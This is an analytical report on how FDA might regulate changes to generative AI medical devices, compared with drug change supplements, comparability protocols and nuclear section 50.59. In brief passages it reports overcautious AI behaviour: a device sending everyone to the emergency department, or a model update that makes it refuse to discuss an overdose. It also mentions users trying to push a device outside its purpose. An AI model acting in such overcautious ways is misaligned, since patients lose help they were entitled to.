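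FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service found that the agency did not appear to have authorized any. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a possible exception, a product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies get AI devices cleared, says a language model handles the product's conversation with the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. Whether the product counts as a generative AI device depends on how central the language model has to be.

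In the paper, FDA rates the risk of a function by what the function does and how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale runs from information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a heart disease risk score, to advice that directs an action, then actions under a clinician's supervision, and finally fully autonomous action. The table arranges some of FDA's examples, as Innolitics reported them.

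| What the software does | Lower consequences if wrong | Higher consequences if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggest hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advise whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust a dose of insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribe antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Start the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

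FDA would judge a function by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not make it less directive. FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do. Software for patients may rate higher on consequences, since patients are less able to check an answer. A device can also do harm by being too cautious, for example by sending everyone to the emergency department.

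Covington noted that FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The grid also does not help a company decide whether its software is a medical device.

### Testing open-ended answers

MedTech Dive reported that FDA considers the possible inputs and outputs of some generative AI devices too many to test. FDA suggests a two-stage assessment before sale that borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, whose exams also can't cover every possible case.

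The first is benchmarking, in which the maker runs the device through large sets of standard test cases without involving patients in care. FDA proposes ten elements. Three concern safety, such as recognizing an emergency and staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to get it to do something else. Four concern clinical skill, including drug doses and follow-up questions. Two cover consistency across repeated or reworded questions and across groups of patients. The last applies to agents, which are systems that carry out several steps or use other software, and includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

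The maker would test the finished product with its prompts, tools and filters, "not the foundation model standing alone", so editing a system prompt changes the tested product.

FDA calls the second stage clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. The maker tests the device on inputs from past patients.
2. It runs the device alongside real care, but hides the outputs from the people giving that care (a "shadow deployment").
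3. Actors trained to play patients use the device.
4. Clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. The maker runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice", and it asks how large such studies should be.

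Much of this could carry over to a PCCP. The maker could rerun the same benchmarks on each new version, with the first version's results as the standard to match. In the paper, FDA mentions a PCCP as one way to arrange this.

Having ten elements makes the statistics harder, though. Suppose a plan had one acceptance criterion for each. In the patient monitor example, about 640 events gave a model exactly as good as the original an 80% chance of passing its sensitivity test. With ten independent tests like that, the same model would have only a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing them all. To restore the overall chance to 80%, the model would need about a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes roughly 1,290 cases per test. In practice, a model's results on related skills would tend to rise and fall together, so the problem would be less severe. But the maker would still have a reason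 to ask for wider margins or fewer criteria, and both would let more real declines through.

Another problem, which FDA acknowledges, is that a foundation model may have been trained on the questions in a public benchmark, so that a good score reflects memorization. A device maker that built on another company's model often could not check for this, because it would not know what was in the training data.

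Lenz (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Under FDA's quality rules, acceptance criteria come from a product's design requirements, but FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz argued that this question should have come first. The gap is especially serious for PCCPs. The maker of the patient monitor could define and count false alarms, but a maker that promised "appropriate" answers to patients would first have to define that word in a measurable way.

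### Less evidence before sale, more after it

FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the maker monitors it more closely once it is on the market. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift. FDA asks whether AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

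Innolitics strongly supports trading some premarket study for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study examines one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that premarket studies can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has an interest in the trade because its clients would save money, but its point about versions is sound, since a premarket study goes out of date sooner when the product changes more often.

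Premarket tests are also poor at detecting rare errors. If a device makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its maker can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the maker would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

Monitoring can supply those numbers, but only from people who are already using the product. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of a device's answers and recognize every serious error they see. On average, 100 serious errors will have reached users by the time the reviewers find one. Reviewing 10% would reduce that to 10 but take ten times the work. Letting that many errors through may be acceptable for advice about poison ivy but would be very hard to defend for stroke treatment, which is a good reason to make the trade depend on where a device sits on the grid.

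Lenz doubted that FDA would go through with it. FDA has previously told makers of higher-risk and novel devices that data collected after sale could fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thought that FDA might need new legal powers for some of the monitoring it describes. Existing quality rules require makers to verify a device's design again when they change it, but a generative AI device could get worse without any distinct change that would trigger this requirement.

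### Which changes would need FDA?

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA's options for managing changes, which range from records in the maker's own quality system to prior authorization by FDA and include PCCPs. These are largely the same options that exist for other devices. FDA asks the public which changes a maker could safely handle by itself.

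A PCCP seems to suit a generative AI device best when the device has a narrow job and the change has a predictable purpose. A maker could plan to add newly published treatment guidelines to the sources that the software consults, and fix the questions it must then answer correctly. A move to a better model is much harder to put in a plan, because FDA wants specific modifications and a new general model differs from the old one in many ways. The maker could show that the new model passes the same tests, but would know little about how its behavior had changed outside them. FDA's patient monitor gained one unplanned ability when its maker retrained it, and a new foundation model could bring many.

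### When another company changes the model

Most of these difficulties grow if the device maker does not control the model. Suppose a company sells software that answers patients' questions about their heart medication. It has written the prompts and chosen the medical sources, but it sends each question to a frontier model that another company develops and runs. The developer may change the model at any time, for reasons unrelated to medicine.

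A change to the underlying model could affect how the device behaves. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behavior, content policies, output formatting and version control among the characteristics that depend on that model. If an update made the model more cautious, the software might refuse to discuss an overdose. A different output format could make another part of the device misread a dose. Filters can also change which model answers, as Anthropic's do in Claude Fable 5.

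FDA's ordinary rule is designed for changes that a device's maker chooses and evaluates before selling the changed device. But if the device uses another company's model through a name that the developer can reassign to a new version, the developer can change the device without the maker's decision. Patients will then be using a changed device, and its maker may not know. The model's developer has not sought FDA's permission, and the device maker is still responsible for the product because FDA evaluates the finished device and expects the maker to do the same.

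FDA therefore asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes in a model they do not control. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls, and Innolitics recommends specific ones, but none is enough by itself.

| Measure | What it gives the device maker | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning, where the device always calls one fixed snapshot | Control over when to move to a new version | The developer may withdraw the snapshot or change the filters around it |
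| A contract that requires notice of changes | Time to test before a change arrives | The developer has to recognize which changes could matter to a medical product |
| Running a fixed set of tests every night | A chance to catch a change that nobody announced | Patients may already have used the new version, and the tests cover only part of its behavior |

Pinning a device to a fixed model snapshot does the most to make a PCCP workable. It lets the device maker decide whether to adopt the developer's update, and test the new snapshot while patients continue with the old one. The plan could then list a move to a newer snapshot, require the full set of tests, and forbid release if any of them failed. Without pinning, the device maker can test the new model only after the device has changed, whereas a modification protocol depends on testing before the change.

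Even a pinned snapshot stays available for only a limited time. If a device maker had built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google would have begun rerouting the maker's requests to the next version eight weeks after release. If that version had failed the maker's tests, the maker would have needed another model ready or had to stop the service. A careful plan would settle beforehand what to do in that case. The contract would also have to guarantee that the old snapshot stays available until testing is finished.

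Pinning a model to one version does not solve the information problem either. A manufacturer that rents a model cannot provide the details about data and retraining that FDA expects in a plan, especially for a version the developer has not yet built.

### Foundation model master files

FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary "foundation model device master file". Suppliers already use master files to give FDA confidential information about something that other companies use in their devices. FDA had already suggested using one for AI in 2024, during an early consultation with Innolitics.

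Under this arrangement, the model's developer would send the file to FDA, which would keep it confidential. A device maker that uses the model would ask the developer for permission to cite the file in its own submission. FDA's reviewers could then read the file while they assess the device, but the device maker would not need to see it. Many device makers could cite the same file.

According to Innolitics, FDA's list of possible contents includes:

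- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- known ways in which it fails in healthcare
- benchmark results for different groups of people
- guardrails
- commitments to give notice of updates
- whether audit logs are available

The commitments to give notice are the most useful part of the file for a change control plan. The rest describes the model at one moment and would soon be out of date unless the developer revised it for each new version.

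FDA would not be authorizing a model by accepting a file on it. A general model has no single medical purpose for which FDA could find it safe and effective. The same model could be adequate for explaining a diagnosis in plain language and dangerous for adjusting insulin. Each device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective with its own prompts and users. The file could explain why a model tends to fail in some way, but only tests of the device can show whether the maker has dealt with the problem.

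FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The origin of training data is commercially sensitive and can be a subject of lawsuits. A promise to give notice of updates could slow a developer that changes its products every few weeks. Device makers would get most of the benefit, and medical devices are likely to be a small part of the developer's business.

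Innolitics thinks openness could help a developer compete for medical customers, who would prefer a model that is easier to get through FDA. That might well persuade a smaller developer looking for a niche, but it is less convincing for the largest ones, whose models device makers may want to use even without a file. FDA could make files more attractive by requesting more evidence for devices that rely on undocumented models, though this would put the burden on device makers, who cannot force a developer to file.

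### What commenters and officials said

The comment period for the paper closed on 19 October 2026. The paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

Provider groups mainly wanted FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is persuasive when the choice is between a doctor and a device company, since a doctor sees only a few answers and cannot test the next version. It is less clear what the argument implies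 when the device company buys the model from another developer and can see only part of the system.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worried more about how FDA would use the risk grid. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but called for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, the Chamber argued, makers might describe similar devices differently, and reviewers would have no common standard. It also warned against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden, because makers would then base their designs on the boundary rather than the risk. The Chamber did not want FDA to presume that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians.

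The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected to testing a device's general "competency". It preferred tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to refer one to a doctor, under the conditions of intended use. This fits well with a PCCP, which needs criteria specific enough for a device to pass or fail. The Chamber represents foundation model providers as well as device makers, hospitals and employers, so its members do not all have the same interest in who carries the burden of proof.

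Opinion on monitoring was already divided before this paper. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, opposed universal monitoring requirements in its comments on an earlier FDA request about how AI devices perform in use. AdvaMed wanted FDA to rely on existing quality rules and match monitoring to risk. Companies would welcome the lighter review before sale that FDA proposes, but FDA could justify it only with firm duties afterwards, which may be difficult to get if the industry holds to that view.

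The day after the comment period closed, US and UK regulators spoke at the MedTech Conference in Boston about their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Jessica Paulsen, now deputy director for AI and software at the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said in a statement before the conference that "regulation must keep pace" with AI and called for close work with FDA and other regulators.

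The UK has gone further than FDA in committing to a direction. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) announced that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare in October, in support of regulation throughout a product's life. The MHRA is testing this approach in AI Airlock, a program in which it works with companies on AI devices under supervised conditions. Paulsen argued for cooperation because these are "global technologies". For example, a single update by a model's developer can reach devices in the US and the UK on the same night.

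## How do drug makers change an approved drug?

A drug can stay on sale for decades while its maker replaces machines, suppliers and factories. FDA therefore had detailed rules for changing approved drugs long before it authorized the first PCCP. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) implemented a 1997 law and gave the rules their current form.

The main rule, 21 CFR 314.70, covers drugs that FDA approved through a new drug application (NDA). A parallel rule covers biological products such as vaccines. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires the maker to notify FDA of every change to a condition established in the application, unless the application already allows that variation. A drug maker therefore mainly decides how soon it has to tell FDA about a change, whereas a device maker can record a small change in its own files without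 notifying FDA.

### The reporting tiers

The tier depends on how likely a change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. CBE stands for "changes being effected".

| Tier | Potential for harm | Example from the regulation | When the maker may sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial | A new method of sterilizing the drug | After FDA approves the supplement |
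| CBE-30 supplement | Moderate | For a protein drug, equipment of a different design that leaves the process and its settings alone | 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, unless FDA objects |
| CBE-0 supplement | Moderate, in a category FDA has chosen for faster treatment | An extra quality test in the drug's specification | As soon as FDA receives the supplement |
| Annual report | Minimal | A replacement machine with the same design and operating principles | At once, with a report to FDA in the next annual report |

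Similar changes can fall into different tiers. A change in bottle shape goes in the annual report if the bottle holds the same number of tablets as before, but it needs a CBE-0 supplement if the drug is a nonsterile liquid. Switching from a vial to a syringe needs prior approval if it may affect the drug's impurities.

For every tier of manufacturing change, the maker must assess the effects before it sells the changed drug. During the 30-day wait, FDA can stop the change by replying that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. If FDA disapproves a change after sales have begun, it can order the maker to stop distributing the drug.

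Under review goals that run through fiscal year 2027, FDA aims to act within four months on 90% of manufacturing supplements that need prior approval, and within six months on 90% of the others. FDA can take longer on the others because the maker can sell the changed drug before FDA decides, but patients may then take that drug for five months or more before the decision.

FDA met all ten of its review goals for submissions from fiscal year 2024, and at the end of fiscal year 2025 it was meeting eight of ten for that year's submissions, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. The goals don't cover labeling supplements or annual reports. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA's proposal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same goals for manufacturing supplements. One of these goals, four months, is shorter than the 180 days for a device supplement.

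### Why a warning can change at once

Most changes to a drug's label need prior approval. The main exception lets a maker with "newly acquired information" make the label more cautious as soon as FDA receives the supplement. The maker may add or strengthen a warning, add a dosing instruction meant to make the drug safer, or delete an unsupported claim that the drug works. A new warning still needs evidence of a causal link, and the summary at the top of the label generally can't change without prior approval.

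A new indication has no such exception, so the maker must file what FDA calls an efficacy supplement, which follows the same procedures as a new application. Under eCFR's *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application*, the supplement needs only the information that supports the change. The maker doesn't have to prove the drug's chemistry again, but it must show that the drug works for the new condition, usually with controlled clinical studies. FDA aims to act on 90% of standard efficacy supplements within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six.

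The two kinds of change do different harm if the maker is wrong. Suppose a company learns that its drug can damage the liver. While it waits for permission to add a warning, doctors keep prescribing the drug without knowing what to watch for. If the warning later proves mistaken, some patients will have missed a useful treatment, but FDA can correct the label. A mistaken new indication exposes new patients to the drug's side effects for no benefit. Delay also harms patients when the new use works, and FDA accepts that harm in exchange for evidence.

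FDA also has less reason to suspect that a warning is self-serving, because a new indication usually increases a company's sales and a warning usually reduces them. A company might still add poorly supported warnings to protect itself from lawsuits, which is one reason to require evidence of causation.

A drug maker can add a severe new warning sooner than a narrow new indication, even though the warning can affect prescribing much more. Under the rule, the timing depends on whether a change adds caution or expands use, as well as on its size. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could tighten a model's safeguard faster than it could loosen one.

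### Comparability protocols

A drug maker can also agree in advance with the FDA on the tests for a manufacturing change. A comparability protocol describes the planned change, the tests and studies, and the acceptance criteria that would show no adverse effect on the drug. The maker submits it in the original application or later in a prior approval supplement.

A comparability protocol typically lets a drug maker report a change in a lower tier. Under FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022), a change that would ordinarily need prior approval typically drops to a CBE-30 or CBE-0 supplement, and one that would need a CBE supplement drops to the annual report.

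FDA expects the maker to compare the drug before and after the change, side by side if possible and generally at commercial scale. The maker's routine tests of each batch are usually not enough, because the maker chose them to confirm that an established process is still working. A new process might introduce an impurity that those tests weren't designed to detect.

FDA advises against a protocol for several kinds of change:

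- an unspecified plan, such as "to modify the manufacturing process"
- a change to a product so hard to characterize that tests chosen in advance can't determine the effect
- a change that needs animal safety or clinical data
- a change that would alter what the label says about safety or efficacy

For some of these changes, a maker may still use a protocol to agree with FDA on what data it will need, but it would generally have to wait for FDA to approve the change itself.

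### What the approval fixes

Companies that sell a drug in many countries face a further delay because each regulator decides separately. *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management*, from ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, reported that even a simple manufacturing change could take more than five years to be approved worldwide. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, addressed this delay in guideline Q12.

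ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019) divides the manufacturing information in an application into two kinds. "Established conditions" are the legally binding details needed to assure the drug's quality, and the company must report any change in them to the regulator. The rest is supporting information, which the company can change without telling the regulator.

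An annex in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle* applies this to the powder blending step for a tablet. In the example, the company needs prior approval to change the operating principle, diffusion mixing. It only has to notify the regulator if it changes the type of blender, the 200 kg scale, or the permitted ranges for speed (10–20 revolutions per minute) and time (15–25 minutes). It can adjust the speed and time freely within those ranges.

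A company that understands its process well can justify fewer established conditions and can base them on results instead of settings. In another of EMA's examples, instruments measure impurities during production, and a mathematical model adjusts the process in response. The binding conditions are then the measurements and their limits, and changing them requires prior approval.

Citeline's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight* reported that Sandoz had cut the established conditions in one biologics application by 19%. Most companies that used parts of Q12 in their FDA applications had gained lighter oversight of later changes, though some ran into problems.

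Q12 also provides for a post-approval change management protocol. FDA uses this as another name for a comparability protocol.

### A second factory

In one of EMA's examples, a company that sells a tablet wants a second factory to make the active ingredient. In its protocol, the company assesses the risks and commits to making three consecutive batches at the new site, all of which must meet the approved specification. The new factory must also have an acceptable inspection record and similar equipment, and the company may not change the chemical route or the impurity profile.

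Suppose that in the United States this change would normally need prior approval, and that FDA agrees to a CBE-30 supplement instead. The company then follows these steps:

1. It checks that the original risk assessment still holds. If the risk has changed substantially, the agreed tier may no longer apply.
2. It makes and tests the three batches and starts stability studies, which show how the product ages in storage.
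3. If every criterion is met and the company's quality unit approves the change, it sends FDA the supplement.
4. It waits 30 days and, if FDA does not object, begins to sell tablets made with the new ingredient.
5. It reports later stability results in its annual reports.

If a batch fails, the company must not sell the product. It can discuss a revised protocol with FDA or pursue the change under the ordinary tiers.

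The protocol cuts the final wait from about four months to 30 days. FDA still has to review the protocol first, which can take another four months if the company didn't include it in the original application. For a single change, the total review may be no shorter, but FDA can review the protocol while the company equips the factory. The company saves more time if it reuses the protocol for a third or fourth site.

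The drug maker's supplement must still confirm that the change met all the criteria, and FDA recommends that it include the data, an updated risk assessment and an explanation of any minor deviations. FDA generally requires at least a CBE-30 supplement for a new site, because it can't judge years in advance what condition the factory will be in. It may also withdraw the lower reporting tier if an inspection finds serious problems.

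Three batches are weak statistical evidence on their own. If one batch in five from the new factory were faulty, all three would still pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The company and FDA can accept so few because they also know the chemistry, the equipment and how the process has behaved before.

### How the protocol differs from a PCCP

Both plans describe the change, set tests with acceptance criteria and assess the risks. They differ more in what happens after FDA agrees.

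| | PCCP | Comparability protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Usual aim | Often to improve the device | To show that the change has not harmed the drug |
| After the change passes | The maker records it and releases it | The maker also reports it to FDA, with data |
| Small departure from the plan | Generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded, though FDA invites discussion of insignificant ones | Acceptable if it doesn't affect quality or the protocol's technical principles, and the maker reports it |
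| Better test found later | The maker needs a new submission to revise the plan | The maker can often substitute the test through a CBE supplement |

The reporting duty is the most important difference. Even for changes in the lowest tier, a drug maker must send FDA a description of the change and the test data within about a year. FDA could ask for annual reports on changes made under a PCCP without giving up the speed that makes the plan useful.

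Comparability protocols also deal more directly with surprises. A drug maker must not sell the changed product if it finds an "unwanted, unintended, or unpredicted outcome" that affects quality, even if every listed criterion was met. Such a rule only works if the maker notices the outcome. In FDA's example of the patient monitor that learned to predict instability, the plan had no comparable rule for a new ability that the maker did not advertise.

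### Is a retrained model the same product?

Most of these rules assume that the maker is still producing the same substance. A chemist can make a small molecule by a new route and then confirm that its structure is unchanged. A new molecule needs a new application, regardless of manufacturing quality. For an NDA that relies partly on others' studies, the eCFR explicitly bars a company from using a supplement to switch to a different active ingredient.

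Drug regulators don't require a biological drug, the closest case to a retrained model, to keep exactly the same molecule after a change. A test that strict would make every retrained model a new product, because retraining is meant to change the model's weights, which correspond to the drug's molecule.

These drugs are made by living cells and are often large proteins. A batch contains many slightly different versions of the molecule. A change in how the cells grow can change the protein itself, and a small difference might provoke an immune reaction in patients. FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), another ICH guideline, therefore requires the old and new products to be "highly similar" rather than identical, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any differences will do no harm.

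The guideline recommends measuring important properties by more than one method, since each method can miss something. It also recommends storage studies, because some faults take time to appear. For example, every other test might miss a trace of an enzyme that slowly breaks down the protein. If laboratory tests aren't conclusive, the maker may need animal or clinical studies.

FDA lists five possible results of the comparison. The last column below applies them to AI by analogy, since the guideline doesn't cover software.

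| Result | Advice for a biological drug | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | Treat as comparable | A narrow model gives nearly the same outputs after retraining |
| Apparently similar, but the tests may miss important differences | Do more tests, or animal or clinical studies | A general model gets the same benchmark scores, but the benchmarks cover little of its use |
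| Some differences, with good reason to think them harmless | Treat as comparable | A model words its answers differently, and earlier studies show that users understand both versions |
| Some differences, and harm is possible | Consider animal or clinical studies, since more laboratory data are unlikely to help | A patient monitor begins to predict instability |
| Not highly similar | Not comparable, and outside the guideline | A developer replaces the model with a newly trained one that behaves very differently |

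A retrained model is arguably the same product because its purpose and most of its behavior may be unchanged. Retraining the patient monitor on more records of the same kind resembles running an established process with new raw material. A patient needs the old evidence to still predict how the product will behave, and tests can check whether it does even if the weights have changed. Regulators already accept something similar in drug factories. Some laboratory methods use statistical models to interpret measurements, and EMA's annex does not count maintaining such a model as a change. However, these models only help to test the drug and are not part of it.

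Software also makes the comparison easier in some ways. A developer can keep an exact copy of the old model, whereas old batches of a drug expire and vary. The developer can then test both versions on the same millions of questions without exposing any patient to either one.

The case for calling a changed model a new product is that showing comparability requires knowledge that developers often lack. Protein chemists have some idea which properties affect patients and how to measure them. Developers can read every weight in a model but generally can't predict from the weights what it will do in an untested situation. A general model also faces a far wider range of conditions than a drug, including users who try to make it misbehave. Such a model looks much like the hard-to-characterize products for which FDA discourages comparability protocols.

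Under Q5E, even a change that significantly improves a drug's safety or efficacy may mean that the old and new products are not comparable. The regulator may well accept the better product, but the company can't assume that its old evidence applies. This matters for AI models because improvement is the usual reason for retraining them.

Drug rules treat many changes to a formula as major even when the active ingredient stays the same. For the type of NDA mentioned above, changing the inactive ingredients can make a different drug if the company needs a new clinical study to show that the new version is safe or effective. By the same logic, new scaffolding around an AI model could create a new product, even with the weights unchanged, if it lets the model do things that nobody tested before.

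The most useful test from drug regulation is therefore whether the old evidence still applies. It often will when a company retrains a narrow model on similar data, so a plan approved in advance can work there, but it mostly won't for a new general model. Fine-tuning a frontier model can fall anywhere between these two cases. If the model's benchmark scores don't change, the fine-tuning would often belong in the second row of the table, where the right response is more testing before anyone calls the two versions comparable.

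## How do nuclear plants decide which changes need permission?

The owner of a nuclear power plant replaces pumps, rewrites operating procedures and updates safety calculations for as long as the plant runs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, reviews only some of these changes in advance. Under section 50.59 of its regulations, the licensee (the company that holds the license) decides whether a change needs permission, but it has to answer a fixed set of questions and report the results.

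The Atomic Energy Act requires a license amendment for significant changes and gives the NRC wide discretion to decide which changes are significant, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026. The NRC uses Section 50.59 to make that distinction for plants now in operation.

### The eight criteria

The licensee judges each change against its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it is designed to withstand. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a licensee must obtain a license amendment before changing the plant or procedures described in the report, or running a test the report does not describe, if the change or test requires new technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Technical specifications are the operating limits and equipment requirements attached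 to the license.

Four of the criteria limit how much worse a change may make the plant. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in:

- the frequency of an accident that the report has evaluated
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- the consequences of an accident that the report has evaluated
- the consequences of a malfunction of equipment important to safety

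The other four do not depend on the size of an increase. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would:

- make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report
- make possible a malfunction of important equipment with a different result from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel or the containment building
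- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analysis

The criterion on methods stops a licensee from using a more favorable calculation to make a worse plant look just as safe. The licensee may change part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or use another method that the NRC has approved for the same purpose. In 1997, NRC staff advised that a licensee must analyze the plant before and after a change with the same valid method. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference in the results came from the plant or the calculation. FDA reasoned similarly about the ventilator software whose maker had switched to a different reference standard.

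### From a proposed change to an inspection

Most licensees follow NEI 96-07, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.187. The rule and the guide together give the following procedure.

1. The licensee checks which rule applies. Some changes, such as those to emergency plans, have their own criteria. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment.
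2. It screens the change. Under the rule, a "change" must affect a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. NEI 96-07 sends only adverse effects on to a full evaluation. The licensee can therefore repaint a wall or install an equivalent part without answering the eight questions.
3. If the change does not screen out, the licensee writes a 50.59 evaluation, which answers each question and gives the reasons.
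4. If any answer is yes, the licensee applies for an amendment, redesigns the change or drops it.
5. If every answer is no, it makes the change and keeps the evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changed procedures and tests for five years.
6. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation.
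7. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the evaluations and screening decisions, usually after the licensee has made the change.

Suppose a licensee wants to replace the analog controls on two backup pumps with digital ones that run identical software. Each new control may be more reliable, so a malfunction could become less likely, but a single software fault could stop both pumps. If the safety analysis report covers only the loss of one pump, the change would make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report, and the licensee would need a license amendment.

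The licensee can sometimes install and test equipment while it waits for an amendment. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) accepted this where only the use of the equipment needs approval. The licensee bears the financial risk that the NRC will refuse the amendment.

### A list of exceptions, in reverse

A PCCP lists the changes a device maker may make, whereas section 50.59 describes the changes that need permission and leaves the rest to the licensee. The difference matters most for changes nobody foresaw. A PCCP cannot cover them, but a nuclear licensee may make them without permission if they meet none of section 50.59's criteria.

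This gives the licensee far more freedom, since the NRC does not have to agree beforehand on each kind of change or how to test it. The criteria must therefore be broad enough to catch problems the NRC did not foresee. The criteria on new types of accident and new malfunction results do this by covering any that fall outside the existing analysis.

Under a criterion modeled on 50.59, the patient monitor's learned ability to predict instability would need permission if it could cause a new kind of error, even if the maker never advertised the ability.

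A licensee also has to tell the NRC more about its changes than a device maker has to tell FDA about changes under a PCCP. But the NRC may receive the summary up to two years after the change, and under NEI 96-07 the summaries omit changes that the licensee screened out. If a licensee wrongly decides that a change does not affect a design function, an inspector may be the only outsider who could notice.

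### Why the NRC rewrote the test in 1999

The NRC first issued section 50.59 in 1962 and modified some of its criteria in 1968. Under the older version, a licensee needed approval if a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". This was the case if:

- the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction "may be increased"
- the change might create a different type of accident or malfunction
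- the change reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification

Read literally, the words "may be increased" covered any increase, even one too small to measure. Industry guidance from 1989 let licensees disregard an increase so small or uncertain that they could not reasonably conclude anything had changed. The disagreement became more serious in the mid-1990s, when problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut led the NRC to examine more closely how licensees applied the rule, and it found that they applied the criteria inconsistently.

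The name of the test also caused confusion. The evaluation was meant to find changes that might affect the basis on which the NRC had licensed the plant, so that the NRC could confirm for itself that they were safe. But a licensee convinced that a change was safe might see no "safety question" in it. The 1999 revision dropped the phrase and refers instead to the need for a license amendment.

The NRC received comments from 60 organizations and individuals, including 35 utilities with power reactors. Forty endorsed NEI's position, which generally supported the revision. A few thought the NRC could keep the existing rule and endorse NEI's guide. Many worried that the proposed definition of a change would require evaluating even trivial additions. The final definition covers only changes that affect a design function or the related procedures and analyses.

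The NRC used the word "minimal" to let licensees make changes with very small adverse effects while it kept control of anything that could undermine its original decision. It said it wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" in methods of evaluation when results became less cautious. Two clearer criteria, on barrier limits and methods, replaced the old test of a reduced margin of safety. The new section 50.59 took effect in March 2001, after the NRC had issued the accompanying guidance.

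### Putting numbers on "minimal"

The rule does not define a minimal increase. NEI 96-07 says that licensees will usually rely on engineering judgment, but it gives numerical guidelines for those that calculate the effect.

| What increases | Increase that still counts as minimal |
|---|---|
| Frequency of an accident | Up to 10%, or more if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million per year |
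| Likelihood of an equipment malfunction | Up to a doubling, measured for the individual component |
| Radiation dose from an accident or malfunction | Up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, if the new dose also stays within the NRC's review guideline for that event |

If the safety analysis predicts an accident once in 1,000 years, a change may increase the frequency to about once in 909 years. A change may also increase a valve's failure rate from one in 1,000 attempts to two in 1,000. If a severe loss of coolant would expose someone at the plant boundary to 15 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and both the limit and the guideline are 25 rem, the gap is 10 rem, so the licensee may accept an increase of 1 rem.

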